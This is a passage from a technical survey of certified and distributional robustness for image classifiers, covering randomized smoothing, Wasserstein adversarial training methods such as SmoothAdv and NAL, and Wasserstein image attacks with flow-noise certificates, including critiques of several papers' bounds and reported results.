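| FGSM | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed filters did slightly better on every test, but this may have little to do with fixing them. A vote among separately trained networks often beats a single network, and this vote took 11 rounds of training. With 10,000 test images, a gap of half a point could also be due to chance. Both defences did better against AutoAttack than against PGD, although AutoAttack is normally stronger, so AutoAttack probably missed many successful perturbations.

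The experiment does not test the theorem on stored noise either. That theorem concerns one trained classifier run with several stored draws, while here each network learned to work with its own filters. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar theorem holds for such training. The results are also not evidence for or against the Gaussian bound, because the total variation formula applies to noisy inputs and the randomness here was in the network's weights.

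## Training smoothed classifiers against a Wasserstein adversary

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy copies of clean images. Training can also use noisy copies of images that an adversary has perturbed. The limit on the adversary's perturbations may apply to each image separately or, as a Wasserstein budget, to the whole training set.

A smoothed classifier needs noise during training as well as at test time. In *A Distributional Robustness Certificate by Randomized Smoothing*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) found that an MNIST network trained without noise had almost no resistance to attacks, even when they added noise at test time. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* also describes training on noisy data as crucial for smoothed classifiers.

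### Attacking the average prediction

SmoothAdv, the method of *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trains against a pointwise adversary. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. Within a fixed radius of each image, SmoothAdv searches for the x′ that maximises

−log E[F_y(x′ + η)].

This is the loss of the averaged prediction. A similar expression, E[−log F_y(x′ + η)], is the average of the losses, and maximising it can lead to a different attack. Suppose there are two labels. Perturbation A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 80% of noisy copies and 10⁻¹⁰ on the rest, while perturbation B gives it 0.3 on every copy. The average loss is 4.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so an attack that maximises it selects A, even though the majority vote is still correct. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.23 for A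 and 1.2 for B, so SmoothAdv selects B, which makes the majority vote wrong. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average loss and found it ineffective.

In training, SmoothAdv estimates the average prediction from one to eight noise draws, perturbs the image by gradient steps, and then updates the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. This raised certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least a given certified radius. On CIFAR-10, with the best network chosen separately for each radius, certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73% at a radius of 0.25 and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, without noise in the attack, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

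### Noisy adversarial learning

Yang and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a Wasserstein budget. The adversary moves a clean input x₀ to x, and the network receives x + η. They seek the largest expected loss over all distributions of noisy inputs whose transport cost from the clean distribution is at most ρ, with squared distance as the cost. Using duality, they give an upper bound for every γ ≥ 0:

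worst expected loss ≤ γρ + E [ max over x of E_η ( ℓ(θ; x + η) − γ‖x + η − x₀‖² ) ].

The inner expectation is over the noise, and the outer one is over clean inputs. This order follows the proof in the supplement. The paper's main text instead puts the maximum inside the expectation over the noise, which would let the adversary see η before choosing x. The adversary could then subtract the noise and place the noisy input anywhere, so the bound would be the same as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's bound without noise.

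Their training algorithm, noisy adversarial learning (NAL), keeps γ fixed and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and start with x = x₀ for each.
2. Draw s noise vectors, compute the gradient of ℓ(θ; x + η) − γ‖x + η − x₀‖² with respect to x for each, and average the gradients.
3. Move x by 1/(2γ) times the average gradient. Do steps 2 and 3 K times in all.
4. Adjust θ by a gradient step that lowers the loss at x + η, averaged over the noise vectors and the batch.

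The default is K = s = 4, so each update needs 20 gradient computations per image, 16 for the attack and 4 for the network. At test time the classifier again receives noisy copies.

When Yang and colleagues removed the noise from the penalty on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was far lower, and they concluded that the noise is an inherent part of the design. On average, though, the noise adds the same constant to the penalty for every x, so it should not change which x is best for the attack.

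A likelier explanation is that four noise vectors are too few to average out. With a step size of 1/(2γ), step 3 gives

new x = x₀ + g/(2γ) − η̄,

where g is the average gradient of the loss and η̄ is the mean of the s noise vectors. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1 and s = 4, η̄ has a length of about 2.8, three times the typical perturbation of 0.92 that the paper reports for γ = 1.5. The pseudocode draws no new noise for step 4, so the network trains on x₀ + g/(2γ) plus noise from which the mean has been subtracted. With s = 1 the noise would cancel completely. The experiment may therefore have compared two different amounts of training noise.

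### How noise smooths the loss

Averaging over Gaussian noise removes the restriction that kept networks with ReLU units out of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's guarantee. The averaged loss is

ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + η)] = ∫ ℓ(t) p(t − x) dt,

where p is the density of the noise. Because x appears only in p, differentiating with respect to x never requires differentiating ℓ, so corners and even jumps in ℓ do no harm. If ℓ jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0 on a line, for example, ℓ̂(x) is the smooth curve Φ(x/σ).

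The second derivative of ℓ̂ in any direction is

(1/σ²) × E[ℓ(x + η)(N² − 1)],

where N is the component of the noise in that direction, divided by σ, and so is standard normal. If ℓ lies between 0 and M, the terms with N² and with 1 each contribute at most M/σ². The second derivative is therefore at most 2M/σ² in size, which means that the gradient of ℓ̂ changes by at most 2M/σ² per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues state this constant in their supplement, but their main text omits σ² and gives 2M. At σ = 0.1 that is a factor of 100. The supplement's proof also uses the squared length of the whole noise vector and then loses a factor of d, the number of input values. The result is still correct, because only one component of the noise matters in each direction.

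The constant can be smaller. The second derivative is at most 0.484M/σ², because N² − 1 has mean 0 and its positive part has mean 0.484.

The penalty γ‖x − x₀‖² has second derivative 2γ in every direction, so the general bound guarantees that the penalized loss has a single peak when γ exceeds M/σ². This threshold is 100M for σ = 0.1, the value used for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and 400M for σ = 0.05, the value used for MNIST. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so M exists only if one caps the loss. Capping it at 2.3, the loss of a network that gives ten labels equal probability, would require γ > 230 at σ = 0.1. Even the sharper constant would require γ > 56, whereas the experiments used γ between 0.25 and 5.

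The guarantee therefore does not cover the reported experiments, although the loss of a particular trained network may curve much less than the worst case. Raising γ enough to satisfy the condition would make the attack very weak. The gradient of ℓ̂ has length at most 0.399M/σ, so at γ = M/σ² no input moves by more than 0.2σ. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.02, compared with the reported 0.92. The sharper constant allows moves of up to 0.82σ, or 0.08.

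Yang and colleagues also state that training converges at the same rate as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's method. That rate requires the loss to be smooth in the network's parameters as well as in its input, and adding noise to the input does not ensure this. For example, if all the weights leading into a ReLU unit are zero, its output is max(0, b), where b is the unit's trainable bias. This function has a corner at b = 0 however much noise is added to the input.

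### Noise uses up the budget

The budget ρ limits the distance between clean inputs and noisy perturbed inputs, so it has to cover the noise as well as the attack. For independent noise,

E‖x + η − x₀‖² = ‖x − x₀‖² + dσ².

Substituting this into the upper bound gives

γ(ρ − dσ²) + E [ max over x of ( ℓ̂(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖² ) ].

This is the ordinary dual bound for the smoothed loss, with a budget of ρ − dσ² instead of ρ.

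Yang and colleagues define ε² = ρ as the mean of ‖x + η − x₀‖² over the training images and the noise. By this definition, ε is at least σ√d even if the adversary does nothing, but all the values they report are smaller than that.

| Dataset | dσ² | Smallest possible ε | Reported ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.96 | 1.40 | 0.21 to 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 30.7 | 5.54 | 0.40 to 1.53 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 122.9 | 11.1 | 0.93 |

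The reported values probably measure the adversary's moves without the noise, which contradicts the formula. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues say that the measured ρ tends to rise with the noise level, as it should if ρ includes the noise.

For CIFAR-10 with γ = 1.5, the reported ε of 0.92 means that ρ is about 0.85. If the noise counts towards this budget, the noise alone exceeds it by 29.9. Pairing noisy images with different originals would hardly reduce the transport cost, because noise in 3,072 dimensions seldom brings an image closer to any other. For 50,000 training images, the transport cost of any noisy distribution is at least about 30.4, so no noisy distribution is within the budget and there is no worst case to bound.

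The theorem can also fail when some noisy distributions are within the budget. Its proof assumes that the noise is independent of the clean input paired with each noisy input, but this may not hold for the optimal coupling. Suppose clean inputs are single numbers from N(0, 1) and σ = 1. The noisy inputs then have distribution N(0, 2). Stretching the clean distribution by √2 produces this distribution with a mean squared displacement of only 0.17, so it is within a budget of ρ = 0.5 even without an attack. If the loss is 0.5 everywhere, the stated bound at γ = 2 is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −0.5, below the true loss. Limiting the adversary's own mean squared perturbation to ρ − dσ² would repair the theorem.

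This accounting also undermines the claim that smoothing lowers the worst-case loss. Yang and colleagues compare the worst loss over noisy distributions within ρ with Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's worst loss over all distributions within ρ. The second set contains the first, so the worst loss over noisy distributions cannot be higher. The inequality is true, but it is not evidence that noise protects a classifier, because it would hold for any other restriction on the adversary. The abstract of the journal version, *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), repeats the claim of a tighter bound.

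A fair comparison gives the adversary the same budget before the noise is added. Smoothing can then increase the worst-case error, as it does for small budgets in the running example.

The training algorithm remains valid despite these objections. For a fixed γ, the terms γρ and γdσ² do not depend on the network, so minimising the bound means minimising the ordinary dual objective for the smoothed loss. Measuring ρ without the noise and using ℓ̂ in the dual formula also gives a valid bound on the expected loss.

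### Accuracy under attack

Yang and colleagues compared NAL with several other training methods. The table shows accuracy under a pointwise PGD attack with 100 steps and a Euclidean radius of 0.92. Stability training penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and noisy copies of an input.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 97.2% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
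| Noise only | 97.1% | 22.5% | 20.7% |
| Stability training | 97.8% | 31.9% | 22.7% |
| SmoothAdv | 98.3% | 48.3% | 33.0% |
| TRADES | 98.1% | 50.2% | 34.9% |
| NAL | 98.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

On CIFAR-10, NAL also had higher clean accuracy (85.4%) than SmoothAdv (80.1%) and TRADES (79.5%). In separate tests on networks with ELUs, it did better than Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's method at every γ tried. The tests did not include a distributional attack, so they don't measure how well NAL resists the adversary it trains against.

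Several of the results are hard to believe. PGD training is designed to resist this kind of attack, so its accuracy of 0.8% on CIFAR-10 suggests a fault in that comparison. Two tables also report NAL's accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with apparently identical settings (σ = 0.1, γ = 1.5 and K = s = 4). Clean accuracy is about 85% in both, but accuracy at a radius of 1 is 64.7% in one and 39.2% in the other. SmoothAdv scored 44.0% at that radius with the same σ, so NAL outperforms it there only if the higher figure is right.

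With γ = 0.25, NAL supposedly kept 76.2% accuracy at a radius of 1.53, only 4 points below its clean accuracy. TRADES kept 36.7% and SmoothAdv 31.7%. The RobustBench networks that Bai and colleagues tested averaged 75.8% under AutoAttack at a third of that radius. In another table, for σ = 0.12 and K = 8, accuracy at a radius of 1.75 was 73.7% with one noise draw in training and 37.6% with four, although according to the text, the number of draws has little effect. Such large differences suggest that the attack missed many successful perturbations.

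One possible reason is that the attack did not average over the noise. Yang and colleagues report the attack's step count and step size but mention no averaging. When a classifier adds noise, a gradient computed from a single draw can be a poor guide to the perturbation that works best across many draws. The tests in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* averaged over as many as 128 draws, and using more brought no substantial improvement. A weak attack would favour NAL over TRADES, which does not rely on noise. It would also favour SmoothAdv, so it cannot by itself explain why NAL beat SmoothAdv.

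A test with transferred attacks is more reassuring. Perturbations computed for one network damaged other networks less than perturbations computed directly for those networks. If the gradients had been useless, the transferred attacks would often have done more damage.

In certified accuracy, which does not depend on the strength of an attack, NAL was about level with stability training or slightly below it on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the choice of γ. However, these certificates do not show what happens at a radius of 0.92, because with σ = 0.1 and 100,000 noisy copies no certified radius can exceed about 0.38.

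### A budget applied before the noise

*DRF* (Wang, Zhou and Liu, AAAI 2024) applies the budget to the perturbed inputs before the noise is added, so the noise now affects only the loss and uses none of the budget. This distributional robustness framework rests on a theorem that extends the earlier duality formula to the smoothed loss ℓ̂. As in Bui and colleagues' framework, an infinite cost for moves beyond a fixed radius makes pointwise methods special cases. In *DRF*, these methods are SmoothAdv and Consistency, which adds a penalty when predictions vary between noisy copies of the same image.

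The implementation uses Euclidean distance as the cost, so the adversary has a W_1 budget. It attacks the averaged prediction as SmoothAdv does, but with a penalty of γ per unit of distance in place of a fixed radius. After each batch, it adjusts γ by the same rule as Bui and colleagues' method. (The published pseudocode subtracts the penalty itself from every pixel value, where one would expect its gradient, probably a misprint.)

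The algorithm differs from the theorem in two ways. First, for SmoothAdv, the theorem concerns the average loss, while the attack maximises the loss of the averaged prediction. Second, unlike squared distance, distance does not curve upward along a line leading away from x₀, so raising γ may not remove extra peaks until it is so high that the images stop moving.

Wang and colleagues measure success mainly by the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. On MNIST, their framework raised this average by 0.001 to 0.012. The largest gain came at σ = 1, where SmoothAdv's average rose from 1.776 to 1.788. Starting with a higher γ raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at large radii.

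Their results also allow a test against the W_1 adversary. The last column of the next table is calculated with the earlier rule for majority votes, in which the adversary flips the images with the smallest certified radii first. The calculation rounds each radius down to the nearest listed value and ignores sampling error.

| Training on MNIST, σ = 1 | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 2.5 | Accuracy under a W_1 budget of 0.1, at least |
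|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1.620 | 96.3% | 10.9% | 78.1% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.776 | 95.7% | 22.2% | 78.0% |
| SmoothAdv with the framework | 1.788 | 95.6% | 24.2% | 77.8% |
| Consistency | 1.818 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 76.0% |
| Consistency with the framework | 1.824 | 94.1% | 28.5% | 75.9% |

The ranking by average certified radius is the reverse of the ranking by guaranteed accuracy under attack, although some of the differences are too small to matter. Training with a distributional adversary did not improve guaranteed accuracy against such an adversary at this budget. Most of its improvement came at large radii, on images that a W_1 adversary would not attack because others can be flipped with smaller perturbations. At a budget of 0.5, SmoothAdv guarantees at least 49.1% accuracy with or without the framework. With σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, SmoothAdv does beat noise-only training,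 with guaranteed accuracy of 86.6% against 84.8%, and the framework adds about 0.1 points.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem is general. A classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. It is right under any noise on images with that label, so its true radius there is infinite, and only σ and the number of noisy copies limit the measured average. The average is also very sensitive to improvements on easy images. Raising the base classifier's probability of a right answer from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the radius, more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 does.

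Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raise the average but consistently make networks less robust on hard images. They reached the highest average yet reported on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend reporting the distribution of p across images instead of the average. The sharper population bounds also require this distribution, for both the single draw and the majority vote. No training method from 2025 or 2026 appears to optimise those bounds directly.

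## Wasserstein distance between two images

A Wasserstein constraint can also apply to a single image. Scaling the image so that its pixel intensities add up to 1 makes it a distribution over pixel positions. The adversary may move intensity from one pixel to another, and each move is measured as the amount moved times the distance in pixels. The W_1 distance is the smallest total needed to turn the original image into the altered one, and the adversary's budget limits this distance.

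### Why a small shift is cheap

A black image contains a vertical white line one pixel wide and ten pixels tall, where white is 1 and black is 0. Shifting the line one pixel to the right changes twenty pixel values by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √20 ≈ 4.47. The W_1 distance is 1, because all of the intensity moves by one pixel. The table also includes two other changes to the same line.

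| Change | Euclidean distance | W_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the line by 1 pixel | 4.47 | 1 |
| Shift the line by 5 pixels | 4.47 | 5 |
| Move 20% of its intensity 10 pixels away | 0.89 | 2 |

Euclidean distance is the same for a one-pixel shift as for a five-pixel shift, and much smaller for a faint ghost line. Under W_1, the one-pixel shift is the smallest of the three changes. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) measured the same effect on MNIST in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. When they increased a shift from 5% to 20% of the image's width, the average W_1 distance rose from 1.0 to 4.2, but the Euclidean distance only doubled, from 5.2 to 10.3.

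Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2025) proved in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images* that Gaussian pixel noise changes a version of W_2 by an amount that grows with the square root of the noise's standard deviation. Quadrupling the standard deviation therefore roughly doubles the error in W_2, while the error in Euclidean distance quadruples.

### The first attack

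*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced a limit on the Wasserstein distance between an adversarial example and the original image. Its attack adapts projected gradient descent, replacing the result of each step with a nearby image within that limit.

Finding the nearest such image exactly is slow, because a transport plan has an entry for every pair of pixels, or about 615,000 for an MNIST digit. Wong and colleagues added an entropy term to the problem so that they could approximate the solution quickly by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the plan (Sinkhorn iteration). They also let intensity move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood of each pixel.

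With a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.1, enough to move 10% of the image's intensity by one pixel, the attack cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 80.7%.

Wong and colleagues also explained why many existing certificates fail for Wasserstein perturbations. Those certificates track an interval of possible values for each pixel through the network. A budget of 0.01 can empty any one pixel that holds up to 1% of the image's total intensity, so almost every pixel's interval must include black. The certificate then has to cover images in which all these pixels are black at once, even though the budget is too small to produce them.

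### Noise on flows

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave the first certified defence. They describe a perturbation by the flow of intensity between each pair of neighbouring pixels. For a row of pixels x₁, x₂, …, the altered row is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ₋₁ − δᵢ,

where δᵢ is the flow from pixel i to pixel i + 1. Suppose that three pixels change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The flows are δ₁ = 0.3 and δ₂ = 0.3, because 0.3 of the intensity passes through the middle pixel on its way to the third. Their sum, 0.6, is the W_1 distance, since 0.3 of the intensity moves two pixels.

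In a two-dimensional image, intensity can flow between vertical and horizontal neighbours. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and 1,512 such flows. Different flows can produce the same image, because sending intensity around a closed loop doesn't change the image. The W_1 distance between two images is the smallest sum of absolute flows (their ℓ1 norm) that turns one into the other, if the distance between pixels is measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

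The defence adds independent Laplace noise to every flow, applies the noisy flows to the image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions over many noisy copies. Flows are additive, so an adversary who perturbs the image by flows δ shifts the centre of the noise by δ. A certificate against ℓ1 changes to the flows therefore also covers W_1 changes to the image.

The certificate follows from the shape of Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−√2|z|/σ) for a standard deviation of σ. If the adversary's flows have a total size of r, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(√2r/σ). The probability of the winning label can fall by at most this factor, and that of any other label can rise by at most the same factor. If the base classifier gives the winning label with probability p, the vote cannot change as long as

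p ≥ exp(2√2r/σ) × (1 − p).

Wong and colleagues measure the distance between pixels in a straight line, which can be shorter than the horizontal and vertical steps by a factor of up to √2. Dividing the radius by √2 allows for this and gives a certified radius of

R = (σ/4) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is 0.0115.

### Why noise on pixels works less well

One could instead add Laplace noise to each pixel and convert the resulting ℓ1 certificate to a Wasserstein certificate. Moving an amount m of intensity to a neighbouring pixel changes two pixel values by m each, so the ℓ1 distance between the images is at most twice the W_1 distance. This conversion halves the radius, whereas flow noise divides it by only √2. Pixel noise also suits a Wasserstein budget poorly because moving intensity by 20 pixels changes the pixel values no more than moving it by one, while with flow noise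 the longer move changes 20 flows.

Flow noise also preserves more of the picture. Levine and Feizi consider the total intensity in a square of k × k pixels, which might show whether part of a digit is there. Independent pixel noise gives this total a variance of k²σ². With flow noise, flows inside the square cancel out, so only the 4k flows across its edge change the total, and the variance is 4kσ². For a 10 × 10 square, the variance is 100σ² with pixel noise and 40σ² with flow noise. For squares smaller than 4 × 4, flow noise gives the larger variance, four times as large for a single pixel, so the method suits classifiers that rely on broad shapes more than on fine detail.

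The MNIST results support this argument. The median radius in the table is the largest radius within which the vote provably gives the correct label on at least half of the test images.

| σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
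| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best median radius with flow noise is 2.1 times the best with pixel noise, while the conversion alone accounts for a factor of only √2. At σ = 0.01, the base classifier correctly classified 95.0% of images with flow noise and 89.3% with pixel noise.

These radii are very small. The pixel intensities in a typical MNIST digit add up to about 100 white pixels, so a radius of 0.0132 covers moving the intensity of 1.3 white pixels by one position. On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, at 77.6% accuracy. That covers moving about a third of one pixel's maximum intensity in one colour channel by one position.

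As with Gaussian noise, the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. For 10,000 copies at 95% confidence, the limit here is about 2.03σ. At σ = 0.005 this is 0.0101, the same as the median in the table, so more copies would have raised the median.

### Stronger attacks

Under Wong and colleagues' attack, the median perturbation needed to fool the smoothed classifier was about 100 times the median certified radius. The smoothed classifier was more robust than an undefended network on both datasets, but less robust to large perturbations than an adversarially trained one. Levine and Feizi concluded that the field needed better certificates and attacks. Two papers from 2020 showed that the attack had been weak.

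*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) traced the weakness to the approximate projection. In one test, projecting a point onto a ball of radius 0.5 should have given a point exactly 0.5 from the centre, but the approximation returned points at distances between 0.27 and 0.44. This projection keeps pulling an attack back towards the original image. With an exact projection, a budget of 0.005 cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% for the earlier method.

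Hu and colleagues improved the attack by taking larger steps and following the full gradient instead of only its signs. They tested it on the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. At a budget where the original attack left accuracy at 91% on MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered it to 8% and 9%.

They also found two flaws in the original definition of the attack:

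- Scaling each image to a total of 1 hides changes in brightness. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made the adversarially trained network misclassify 86% of MNIST digits, at a Wasserstein distance of zero. The fix is to require that the total intensity stay the same.
- The original attack cut off pixel values outside the valid range after the projection, which can push an image over the budget. With stronger attacks, the excess averaged 50%.

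These results make the certificates look less pessimistic. The attack with exact projection reduced the accuracy of undefended networks on CIFAR-10 to 30.3% with a budget of 0.001, less than five times the best median certified radius. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy to 63.4% at a budget of 0.1 and 13.3% at 0.2, so half of the images are misclassified at roughly nine times the certified median. The smoothed classifier may withstand larger perturbations than an undefended network, but the weak attack probably accounts for much of the factor of 100.

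Stronger attacks also improved adversarial training. Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 56.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.005 against the three attacks they tested, compared with 41.2% for a network trained with the earlier attack.

This kind of training has done little to protect networks against the natural changes that motivated the distance. When Hu and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by 20% of the image's width, an ordinary network was 48.3% accurate and a Wasserstein-trained one 49.3%. On digits rotated by 20°, the Wasserstein-trained network did worse, at 79.1% against 91.9%. The clearest gain was on slightly blurred CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. One reason the training helps so little with shifts is that moving a whole object by one pixel produces a Wasserstein distance of about 1, far more than these networks can withstand.

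### Other uses of flows

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) uses flows without adding noise. An image depends linearly on its flows, so the network's first layer can absorb the conversion from flows to pixels. Each new weight is the difference between the old weights at two neighbouring pixels. Any existing certificate for ℓ1 changes then applies, and the problem with pixel intervals disappears. A budget of ε can change the input to a first-layer unit by at most ε times the largest of these differences.

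On 100 MNIST images and a three-layer network, this method gave certified radii about four times as large as those from flow noise, at a similar clean accuracy of around 98%. However, Wegel and colleagues note that the method scales poorly with network depth. The flow-noise certificate does not depend on depth.

Better ℓ1 smoothing would also increase the certified radius. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes an earlier result that, under uniform noise on [−λ, λ], the probability of each label changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance. Using this noise on flows, with the same standard deviation σ and p = 0.9, would raise the certified radius from 0.55σ to 0.98σ. The 2021 paper's own method gives still larger radii and needs no random sampling, but the paper tests it on changes to pixel values, not flows.

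Flows also apply to signals over time. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of heart recordings by moving parts of the signal earlier or later. Flow noise recovered some accuracy but left the classifiers vulnerable in many cases. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) uses a different distance, which compares the distributions of small patches in an image and its altered version.

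### One budget per image

Wong and colleagues point out that their own method uses Wasserstein distance to perturb each example, while Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi use it to perturb the data distribution. Both distances are transport costs, but an adversary that can move each image only a fixed distance is a pointwise adversary with a different measure of distance. Levine and Feizi's certificate also gives a radius for each image.

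A median radius is therefore of little use for a population budget. If every image has a budget just under 0.0132, the vote at σ = 0.01 stays right on at least half of the MNIST test images. But the median radius does not guarantee that any vote stays right if 0.0132 is only the average budget, because the certified radii could be zero for half of the images and barely above 0.0132 for the other half. An average budget of about 0.0066 might then be enough to flip every vote.

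Using the W_1 distance between images as the cost of moving an input within the population combines the two kinds of constraint. The proof by Kumar and colleagues then applies to the single-draw classifier, because it needs only a concave, increasing bound on the total variation distance between two noisy inputs. For flow noise and two images at a straight-line W_1 distance of d, the densities differ by a factor of at most exp(2d/σ), so the total variation distance is at most tanh(d/σ). An adversary with an average budget of ε can therefore lower accuracy by at most tanh(ε/σ).

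At σ = 0.01, the base classifier correctly classifies 95.0% of noisy MNIST digits. If we ignore sampling error, its accuracy is at least 85.0% for an average budget of 0.001, 48.7% for a budget of 0.005, and 18.8% for a budget of 0.01.
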